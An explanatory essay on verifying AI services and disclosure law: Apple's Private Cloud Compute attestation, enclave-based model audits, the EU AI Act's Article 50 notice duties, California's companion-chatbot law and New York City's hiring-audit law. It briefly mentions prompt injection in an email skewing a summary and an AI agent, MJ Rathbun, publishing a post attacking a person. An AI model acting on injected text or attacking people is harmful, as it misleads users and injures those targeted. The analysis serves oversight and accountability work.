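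Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why ordinary encryption isn't enough. A messaging service can deliver messages it can't read, but a model has to read a request to answer it. A company can promise to delete requests afterwards, but if a software update started recording them, nobody outside the company would know.

### What Apple prepares in advance

Each PCC server has secret keys in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of its hardware. Apple designed it so that nobody can copy or extract the keys that decrypt requests. Before sealing a server, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components. Staff check the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys so that a phone can recognise that they belong to genuine PCC hardware.

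The server also produces a hash, or fingerprint, of its software, called a measurement. It runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while the server is running. Apple left out the remote login tools that engineers normally use to investigate faults, because those tools could expose users' data.

Apple publishes the measurement of every release in a transparency log, a public list that it can add to but cannot delete from without detection. A signature alone would show only that Apple had approved the software, and Apple could secretly approve a version that spies on one user. Phones reject any version that isn't in the log, so Apple would have to list the spying version where researchers could find it. This protection works only if everyone sees the same log.

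### One request

Suppose the manager of the small hotel receives a long email about a group booking and asks her iPhone to summarise it. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues examined Apple's software and found that PCC handles email summaries, while the device handles proofreading. The phone makes this choice without telling the user, and the researchers found no setting that keeps everything on the device.

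The phone first requests a list of available servers, and a program that distributes the work returns, say, five. Each server supplies an attestation, which is a statement signed by its hardware about which software the server is running. The phone checks the signature and certificate, then looks for the measurement in the log. Four of the servers have a measurement beginning `7f3a`, which is in the log, but the fifth server's measurement, beginning `c91e`, is missing from it.

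The phone encrypts the request so that only the four approved servers can read it, even if it reaches the fifth. The phone rejects the fifth server whether `c91e` is an attacker's program, an engineer's test version or a genuine release that Apple has not yet logged, because it cannot distinguish between these cases. If all five servers failed the check, the email would stay on the phone and the manager would get no summary from PCC.

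The encrypted request then passes through a relay that another company runs. The relay can read the phone's internet address but not the email, and Apple's servers never receive the address. The phone also sends a token that proves it is allowed to use PCC but doesn't identify its owner. These measures make it hard for someone who has compromised one server to direct a particular person's requests to it. One of the four servers decrypts the email, runs the model, returns an encrypted summary and deletes the email.

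### Who can check the servers

| Who | What they can check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The phone | Whether a server's measurement is in the log, before sending a request | It cannot judge what the software does |
| Security researchers | The published software, some of its source code and a simulated server that runs on a Mac | They have to work out much of the software's behaviour without source code |
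| The user | A report of requests that left the device | It comes after the event and requires technical knowledge |

Researchers may also have to wait up to 90 days after a release is logged before Apple publishes the software, though Apple promises to publish sooner if the related device update comes out first. Until then, phones may send requests to servers running a release that no outsider has examined. Researchers also can't rebuild the software to check that it matches its source code.

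Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but found that some server-side checks were laxer than documented. The researchers could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The servers also accepted another token after the researchers erased its signature, even though the published source code contains a check for that signature. Neither fault let the researchers read anyone's requests, but the faults show that the source code is an unreliable guide to what the servers do.

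Software that Apple has approved can also have flaws. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports on one that allowed an attacker to write files with the highest level of access and redirect usage data. A phone that checks only whether a release is in the log cannot detect a flaw in that release.

To get the user's report, the hotel manager would open her phone's privacy settings and choose "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report". According to Daring Fireball's *How to Generate a Report of Apple Intelligence Requests* (2025), she can select the last 15 minutes or the last seven days and export a data file. Apple's privacy page adds that the report includes requests to outside AI services she has connected to Apple Intelligence. heise's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found that the report stayed empty for many users,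 for unclear reasons. Even a complete report would mainly help someone who already knew what to look for.

### Google's data centres and similar services

In January 2026, Apple and Google (2026) announced that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published that June, explains how some of the most demanding features will run on Google Cloud, using hardware from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It also keeps an append-only list of the Google Cloud machines in the service, so that nobody can secretly add another.

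Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. InfoQ reported in July that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside Google's, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. For some features that use Google Cloud, users now see a request for permission before their data leaves the device, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026). This notice is much easier to understand than the exported report, but it identifies only the company whose data centre will receive the data.

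Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute, and Meta has Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp. All three companies use protected hardware to process personal data in the cloud without giving their own staff access. Apple promises to delete each request after answering it, whereas Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a memory that persists between sessions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that this memory will let an assistant continue across a person's devices. Users will then need assurance about the version of the software that first received their data and every later version that can read the stored memory.

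### What the proof leaves open

An attestation proves which software is running. To know how that software handles data, somebody has to inspect it. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, express the check in a formula. For a server program B with measurement m(B), and a log L, the device accepts the server when

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L,

that is, when the attestation is valid and the measurement is in the log. The formula contains no condition about what B does with a request.

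Husain and Nguyen demonstrated the gap with a small imitation of an Apple service that certifies photographs. They wrote two programs and put both in the log. Each processed 27 photographs, passed the same checks and returned identical files. But one program also kept about 48 kilobytes of the kind of data used to train a model. The researchers could use that data to reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly.

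The experiment did not use Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple keeps such data. To keep it with PCC, Apple would have to list the offending program in its public log and risk a researcher finding the extra code. That risk is a real deterrent, but only if competent people keep examining new releases. Husain and Nguyen recommend stricter limits on what the software can store or send out, and independent checks of its behaviour.

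The proof also doesn't show whether the model performs well. Dittmar and colleagues tested PCC's model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, between December 2025 and March 2026. Using Apple's 2024 prompting method, they got somewhat lower scores than Apple had published. On a harder version of the test, the model sometimes gave several answers to one question or reasoned in an endless loop. To run these tests, the researchers had to turn off security protections on a Mac, because Apple offers no public way to send the model arbitrary questions. Their scores are for the model Apple used before it announced the Gemini-based ones.

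A prompt injection in the email could also make the hotel manager's summary misleading, even on a genuine server running approved software. If she used PCC to write her reply, the guest would receive no proof of which software produced it.

### Proving that a tested model is the one in use

A safety test is more useful if customers can confirm that the model they are using is the one that passed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this when the model's developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them.

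Both parties therefore send their material, encrypted, to an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read. Suppose an auditor has written 500 secret attempts to make a booking model reveal another guest's door code. The process has three main stages:

1. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can open them.
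2. The enclave runs the test, and the model resists 480 of the 500 attempts. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score of 96 percent, and publishes it in a transparency log.
3. When the model goes into service, another enclave computes its hash and compares it with the one in the log. If they match, each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the test score.

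If the travel company tried to load a cheaper model, the hash would be different and the enclave would stop. This method covers each answer, whereas statistical tests of hosted models need many answers to detect a substitution. A customer could also keep the signed statement and show it to a regulator if the model had passed the test but then behaved badly.

If the travel company forwarded the statement with its booking request, the hotel could also confirm that the tested model had written the message. The hotel would not need to read the customer's instructions to do this if the statement contained hashes of the prompt and answer instead of the text.

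Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a small Llama model on Amazon's secure hardware. The hardware could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs large models, so they quantised the model and ran it on ordinary processors. The table compares the prototype with the same quantised model outside an enclave and the full-precision model on a GPU.

| | In the enclave | Ordinary processors, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
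|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The prototype therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from running without a GPU. At these speeds, a 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes in the enclave and about a second and a half on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. Such GPUs are now in commercial use, and NVIDIA reports that its protected GPUs run models for PCC on Google Cloud. The prototype shows that the design works, but its costs are a poor guide to what a new system would cost.

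The method proves that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the test was good. The score also applies only to what the enclave tested, which may be the model without the travel company's instructions and tools.

The design also allows the developer to have the auditor test a quantised copy and then put the full model into service. The log records that the copy came from the full model, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike, so a cautious customer would want a test of the version that answers its requests.

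### Trust in the hardware and the cost of proof

Within days of Apple announcing PCC, the security firm Trail of Bits objected that users would get only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys (*PCC*, 2024). Apple also designs the servers, approves the software and makes the phone that does the checking. PCC offers good protection against a careless engineer or an outside attacker, but someone who suspects Apple itself of cheating has to trust hardware that Apple controls.

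Some checks come from outsiders, including the observer in the data centre and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's published report (2026) on its controls over setting up PCC servers between May 2025 and April 2026. On Google Cloud, Apple requires proof from at least two independent hardware makers for components that could leak user data, which makes it harder for one dishonest or compromised maker to fake an attestation. But Husain and Nguyen point out that the new arrangement also relies on more companies, and on more hardware and software that could go wrong.

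Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware so that each customer can choose which result to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the model or the secret test questions. Researchers have also shown that people with access to a machine can sometimes defeat its secure hardware. Purely mathematical proofs would not rely on a hardware maker, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower.

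Cost is a greater obstacle for a small deployer than for Apple. Google has begun offering cheaper protected GPU machines in preview, according to InfoQ, but renting the hardware is only part of the expense. Schnabl and colleagues found that many of these platforms are poorly documented and lack easy-to-use software. The travel company would also have to publish its software, or at least let someone inspect it, because a measurement is of little use to a customer if no one knows what the measured program does.

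The customer's device also has to check which software the service is running. Apple could build this check into the iPhone, but the travel company's customers may use any browser, and Apple noted in 2024 that browsers had no widely available way to do it. A model vendor could spread the cost by providing attested models to many small companies. The proof would then cover the vendor's servers, but the travel company would still need to prove what its own software had added to the request and whether it had changed the answer.

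## The European duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI

Apple offers proof of what software its servers run, but no law requires it to. Since 2 August 2026, however, European Union law has required companies to disclose the much simpler fact that an AI is involved. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains four duties of this kind. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

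The EU changed parts of the AI Act shortly before these duties began. It adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, on 8 July 2026, and the amendments came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 50 still applied from 2 August, with one short extension for marking AI-made content.

The Act places two of the duties on providers and two on deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. The travel company behind the booking assistant is a provider, although Chan and colleagues would call it the deployer. Under the Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes, such as a hotel that puts another company's chatbot on its website. People who use AI for purely personal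 purposes have no duties as deployers.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who should receive the information | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | Anyone who interacts directly with the system | The fact is obvious; lawful crime-fighting |
| Mark AI-made content so that software can detect it | Provider | Anyone who comes across the content | Standard editing and minor changes; lawful crime-fighting |
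| Give notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | Everyone exposed to the system | Lawful crime-fighting |
| Label deepfakes and certain published texts | Deployer | Everyone exposed to the content | Lawful crime-fighting; for texts, human review with editorial responsibility |

People must get the information by the time they first interact with the system or are first exposed to it or its output. Breaking any of the four duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a travel company with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000. National authorities enforce most of the rules. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and the Omnibus extended this to cases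 where one company makes the system and another in the same group makes the model.

### The notice that someone is dealing with an AI

The first duty applies when a system can hold a two-way exchange with a person, even if it's only one message and one reply. The Commission includes chatbots, voice assistants and agents that write to people, but not spam filters or simple out-of-office replies. If a hotel employee uses an AI tool to help draft an email, the guest is dealing with the employee and needs no notice. But a company can't avoid the duty just by giving staff the chance to step in, because somebody has to review the AI's text properly and send it.

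One clear notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, conversations with children, and AI companions that people may become attached to. Providers must also design the system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. A sentence in the terms and conditions doesn't count as notice, and neither does a hidden watermark, the word "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI.

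A provider can leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly and wants "almost no doubt left" in the mind of an average member of the likely audience. A coding assistant available only to professional developers or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game would qualify, but a chatbot on an ordinary help desk would not. The police may use an undercover AI agent without telling a suspect if the law authorises it, but people who report crimes to a public chatbot must be told that it is an AI.

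The Commission asks more of agents, which providers must design to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Article 50 itself mentions only the first, so a court might reject the second. When a provider can't know whom an agent will contact, as is often the case, the agent should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The Commission says agents could prove their identity with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets, but it doesn't require this.

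Article 50 applies even to providers who offer a system free under an open-source licence, but not to someone who releases only a component, such as a model. Whoever offers a program like OpenClaw in the EU may therefore have to design its agents to tell people they are AI. Someone running the program at home could still remove the instruction to do so.

### Marks in AI-made content

Providers of systems that generate or alter pictures, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can read the mark. They must also make sure people have a way to detect it. The Commission wants marks to survive ordinary changes to a file and deliberate attempts to remove them, and it wants one company's detection tools to work with another's marks. Providers have to meet these standards only as far as is technically feasible, and the Commission takes cost into account.

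Correcting grammar, translating a text or brightening a photograph does not require a mark, but summarising a text does. The Commission also excludes computer code, very short outputs such as single words, and messages between agents that no person sees.

A mark shows how content was made without identifying who made it. The Commission says that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content, and that they need not keep a full history of where the content came from.

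The Omnibus gave providers until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. From August, a chatbot that also generated images had to tell people they were dealing with an AI, even if its images could stay unmarked until December.

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the marking and labelling duties. The European Commission published the final text on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for providers to combine several layers of marking. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged the code adequate.

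For companies that sign the code, the authorities will mainly check whether they follow it. Other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough, for example by comparing them with the code's measures, and can expect more requests for information. The code doesn't cover telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explains that companies can choose how to do this while taking the guidelines into account.

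### Emotion recognition, deepfakes and published texts

An emotion recognition system infers people's feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. A biometric categorisation system uses such data to sort people into groups, for example by age. If a hotel's telephone system judged from callers' voices whether they were angry, the hotel would have to tell callers that it does this. The notice doesn't have to explain why, although data-protection law may require an explanation. Giving notice doesn't make a system legal, and the Act prohibits most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

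The fourth duty covers deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission also includes depictions of things that don't exist but plausibly could. If a hotel advertised a room with an AI-made picture that made it look larger than it is, the picture would need a label people can see without special software, not just the provider's hidden mark. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works also need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

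Deployers must also label AI-made text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person with relevant knowledge has checked the substance, including the facts, and not just the spelling, and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. If the operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun's post attacking Scott Shambaugh had no such review. But an operator who ran the agent purely as a personal experiment would not be a deployer under the Act, so would not have to label its posts.

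### What people learn in three encounters

The table compares a hotel's customer-service chatbot, an agent that phones a restaurant for a customer named Ana, and an agent that books a room through the hotel's software with no person reading the request.

| Encounter | Who must be told that an AI is involved | What else they should learn | What can stay undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chatbot | The guest | Nothing | The chatbot's provider, model, instructions and test results |
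| Call to a restaurant | The employee who answers | That the agent is calling for Ana | The agent's provider, model, instructions and test results |
| Booking between programs | Nobody at the hotel | Nothing | Everything about the agent |

The chatbot's provider is responsible for the notice, even if the guest sees only the hotel's name. The hotel must give its own notice only if it also counts as the provider, for instance because it had the chatbot built and offers it under its own name. Consumer law also requires the seller to disclose the AI before a sale if it is a main characteristic of what the guest is buying, such as a subscription to a virtual travel adviser. This applies even when the use of AI is obvious.

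On the telephone, the agent has to say at the start that it is an AI. The Commission doesn't accept a distinctive tone alone as disclosure. The agent's voice is also synthetic sound, so the provider normally has to mark it. The Commission makes an exception for live output that nobody records, if marking isn't feasible and the listener knows that an AI is speaking. Ana herself doesn't have to give any notice.

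The employee would probably have asked for a name anyway, and Article 50 gives the restaurant no way to check it. If Ana doesn't turn up, the restaurant can't tell whether she changed her mind, the agent misunderstood her, or someone else used her name. To find out, it would need a telephone number for her or the agent's provider, which the notice doesn't have to include.

If an AI also answers the restaurant's telephone, the two programs may arrange the booking without either having to identify itself to a person there. Ana's agent should still identify itself to her at key steps, such as when it asks her to approve a booking that relies on another AI's output. The Commission excludes exchanges between programs because Article 50 is meant to protect people from deception. But a business can lose money on a fake booking even if no employee reads it. The hotel's software could use Web Bot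 Auth to identify which service sent the request, but only if that service chose to sign it.

The small hotel with forty overnight requests falls between the last two cases. If the manager reads messages sent through the booking form, the agent's provider should expect a person to see them, and the agent should identify itself and its customer. If software accepts the bookings automatically, a manager who later investigates may find no notice in the records.

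### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives people more information than a notice does, but in far fewer situations. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system in one of the areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, which is also on the list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

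Suppose the hotel advertises for a receptionist and uses software to rank the applicants. A rejected applicant could ask how much the ranking counted and the main reasons for the decision. The hotel would not automatically have to name the model or hand over test results. A guest whose booking the chatbot refused would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because hotel bookings are not on the list. The right also does not apply where EU law already provides a similar one, and EU or national law can restrict it.

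An explanation can help the applicant find a mistake in a specific decision, while a notice only tells them that an AI was involved. But applicants need to know an AI was involved before they can ask for an explanation. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

The timetable makes this harder. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of its rules, including Article 86. The Omnibus then postponed the high-risk obligations for uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Article 86 is not one of those obligations but part of a later chapter, in a section on remedies, so the right appears to have begun on the original date. Until December 2027, though, Article 26 does not require the hotel to tell applicants that software ranked them, and the software's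 provider need not supply the documentation that would help the hotel explain the ranking. A rejected applicant may therefore find the right very difficult to use.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 is much narrower. It covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that businesses use only for customer service. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. The National Law Review described California as the first state to combine specific safety requirements for these chatbots with a right for individuals to sue.

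The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot was human. The European rule reverses the default, so a provider must give notice unless it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The difference may be small in practice. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that cautious companies give the notice even if they think many customers don't need it.

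The company must give a notice in any case to users it knows are minors. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required a notice at the start and every three hours for all users. The final text, in the California Legislature's *SB243*, limits the timed reminders to known minors. A company that never asks users' ages may therefore have to give fewer reminders than one that does. The EU sets no fixed interval, but providers there must consider children whenever they are likely to be among the users, whether or not the provider knows a particular user's age.

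Enforcement also differs. The California law has no civil penalties, according to the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*, so it relies on lawsuits by people who have suffered harm. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* says they can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and a court order. If a 15-year-old talked to a chatbot for seven hours without a break, the company would have to give at least two reminders. If a court treated each missing reminder as a separate violation, the minimum would be $2,000, but the family would first have to show that the failure caused an injury, which may be hard if the teenager already knew the chatbot was an AI.

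Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority without proving an injury. The authority can then impose a fine large enough to matter to a big company, but the person who complained doesn't receive the money. A Californian family can sue without waiting for a regulator, but lawsuits work poorly against small harms spread over many people, such as the harm to restaurants from agents that don't identify themselves.

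SB 243 also requires companies to publish their procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From 1 July 2027, they must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These figures describe the whole service, so parents could use them to compare companies but not to find out what a chatbot told their own child.

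### Whether the European duty asks too little or too much

The argument that a bare notice tells people too little rests on the problems that led Chan and colleagues to propose IDs. Shambaugh could see that his attacker was an AI but still had nobody to contact. The notice will also become less informative as more businesses use AI, because a label that appears on nearly every chat doesn't help a guest distinguish a good system from a bad one. The Commission's own guidelines support this argument for agents, since an agent would not need to name the person it is calling for if it were enough to know that the caller was an AI.

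A notice can still matter where people would otherwise believe they were talking to a human. Someone who is lonely may confide different things to a machine, and someone asking about a debt may want to check the answer with a person. But these benefits depend on whether people see the notice and act on it, which experiments can test. Separately, a fraudster who runs a modified agent is unlikely to leave the notice on.

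Complaints about the burden have already affected the law. The EU's legislators wrote in the Omnibus that complying with the AI Act was more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards were late. They were referring mainly to the rules for high-risk systems, but they also gave existing generative systems four extra months to add marks. Companies had less than a fortnight to study the guidelines before the duties began, as William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* noted. Because time was short, the Commission had approved the English text early and left formal adoption until the translations were ready.

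Adding a sentence to a chatbot costs a company almost nothing, but a small company may struggle to mark text so that the mark survives rewriting and other companies' tools can detect it. The objection about burden is therefore much stronger against marking than against the basic notice. Frequent notices can also lead to what the Commission calls "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see all the time. Yet the Commission's narrow reading of the obviousness exception encourages companies to add a notice whenever they are in doubt.

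More frequent reminders would do little for the restaurant, which needs to reach someone when an agent causes trouble. A contact address that forwarded complaints to Ana would help more. Programs could also include this address in requests to other programs, for which Article 50 currently requires no notice.

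## New York City's hiring-software law and how its disclosures were assessed

The European notice duties are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how well they work. New York City has a longer record, having enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission an independent bias test each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants before using the software. Researchers have searched hundreds of employers' websites for these disclosures, and state auditors have examined the city's enforcement.

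### What a disclosure has to achieve

Lawmakers usually require disclosure in order to change something else, in this case discrimination in hiring. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book on what they call targeted transparency, Fung, Graham and Weil describe how this is supposed to work. People choose differently because of what they learn, and the companies that had to disclose the information notice and change what they do. Fung, Graham and Weil argue that this works best when the information fits into a decision people already make. For example, restaurants in Los Angeles County post a hygiene grade in the window, where diners see it while choosing where to eat.

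Ben-Shahar and Schneider are far more sceptical in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that mandated disclosure requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and people must read it, understand it and use it well. Even a short, clear notice competes with all the others a person receives. They also doubt simpler wording would solve the problem.

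On either view, a disclosure has to get through a series of steps. Suppose a Manhattan hotel group uses software to score applicants for receptionist jobs, and Maya is thinking of applying.

| Step | What has to happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The duty applies | The hotel's use of the software fits the legal definition | The manager gives an interview more weight than the score |
| The information exists | An auditor tests the software and the hotel publishes the results | The hotel would rather risk a fine |
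| It is accurate | The results describe how the software treats the hotel's applicants | Most of the data come from other employers |
| It reaches the person | Maya finds the notice and the results | They are on a page she never opens |
| She understands it | She knows what the figures mean | The report doesn't explain them |
| She acts on it | She applies elsewhere or complains | She needs the job |
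| The discloser changes | The hotel improves or drops the software | It never learns why applicants stayed away |

If each of the seven steps independently had a 90% chance of succeeding, all seven would succeed less than half the time. But a disclosure can also work even if nobody reads it, because the hotel might drop the software to avoid publishing a bad result.

### What employers have to do

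The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in an FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers jobs at offices in the city, including remote jobs attached to those offices. It applies whenever software helps decide which applicants advance, even at the first screening, but not when an employer uses software to look for people who haven't applied.

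The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The hotel has duties under the law if it counts the software's score for 60 percent of its decision and the interview for 40 percent, but not if it reverses the weights.

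The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the software. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor can commission an audit for its customers to use, but each employer remains responsible for making sure an audit is done. The published summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group.

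Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software, and say which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. They can do this by email, by post, in the job advertisement or through a general notice on the careers page, so Maya may never receive a notice addressed to her. Unlike the explanation available under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the notice comes before the decision.

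The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as disability laws. If no other law requires an alternative, an applicant who objects to the software has no option except not to apply. DLA Piper therefore overstates what applicants get when it describes a right to opt out of the software.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For software that decides who advances, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who advance. Then

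impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The table uses invented figures for 950 applicants to the hotel group.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
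|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 192 | 38.4% | 1.00 |
| Women | 450 | 146 | 32.4% | 0.84 |
| White | 550 | 210 | 38.2% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 128 | 32.0% | 0.84 |
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 250 | 90 | 36.0% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 200 | 72 | 36.0% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 200 | 56 | 28.0% | 0.70 |

The combined groups matter because Black women do much worse here than the separate figures for women and for Black applicants suggest.

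Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests but does not prove discrimination, and may prompt an investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The hotel could publish its 0.70 and keep using the software without breaking the city's law, but anyone suing it for discrimination could use the figure as evidence.

The auditor can leave a group out of the results if it makes up less than 2 percent of the total. If another 15 applicants were Native American, they would make up 1.6 percent and could be left out.

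The figures may also include little or no data from the hotel itself. An audit can combine data from many employers that use the same software, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs, and an employer using the software for the first time doesn't have to contribute any. Maya might therefore read a ratio of 0.9 based mostly on warehouse and office jobs elsewhere. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules mostly let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The ratio also doesn't show whether the software picks good receptionists, or how it treats older or disabled applicants.

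### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined applicant could find these disclosures. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. For each employer, a student spent up to 30 minutes searching the company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and saved anything that might be an audit or a notice for the researchers to check. The students searched in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began.

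The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Of these, 18 (5 percent) had published an audit, 13 (3 percent) had posted a notice, and 11 had done both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

Most of the students found the search frustrating. Companies put the documents in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, often among privacy notices and diversity reports. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits. Some apparent notices were statements that the company did not use such software. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

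Wright and colleagues also judged that none of the 13 different audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports consisted mostly of tables, and the law doesn't even require them to explain that a lower ratio means a greater disparity. Applicants also can't compare the software with the human reviewers who might replace it, because nobody has to publish ratios for the reviewers.

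A later, broader search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

### Why the researchers did not call it a violation

An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law. Or it may use no hiring software, use it in a way the law's definition doesn't cover, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report where the students missed it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell which of these explanations is true.

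They could not calculate what share of covered employers obeyed the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 used software that it covers. The 18 published audits would mean 90 percent compliance with the audit requirement if 20 employers used such software, but only 9 percent if 200 did.

The researchers also asked the employers by email, with help from the consumer group Consumer Reports. They sent 387 emails and only 26 employers completed the survey, so the answers may not be typical. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. The 23 may well have been right, because the law's definition is narrow and companies that hire Cornell graduates for professional jobs probably rely heavily on interviews.

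Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But in interviews for the companion study *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), people in the auditing business said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with two areas below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the software. If employers with bad results tend to keep them private, people who read the published audits will think hiring software is fairer than it is.

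### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review concluded that the system was "ineffective".

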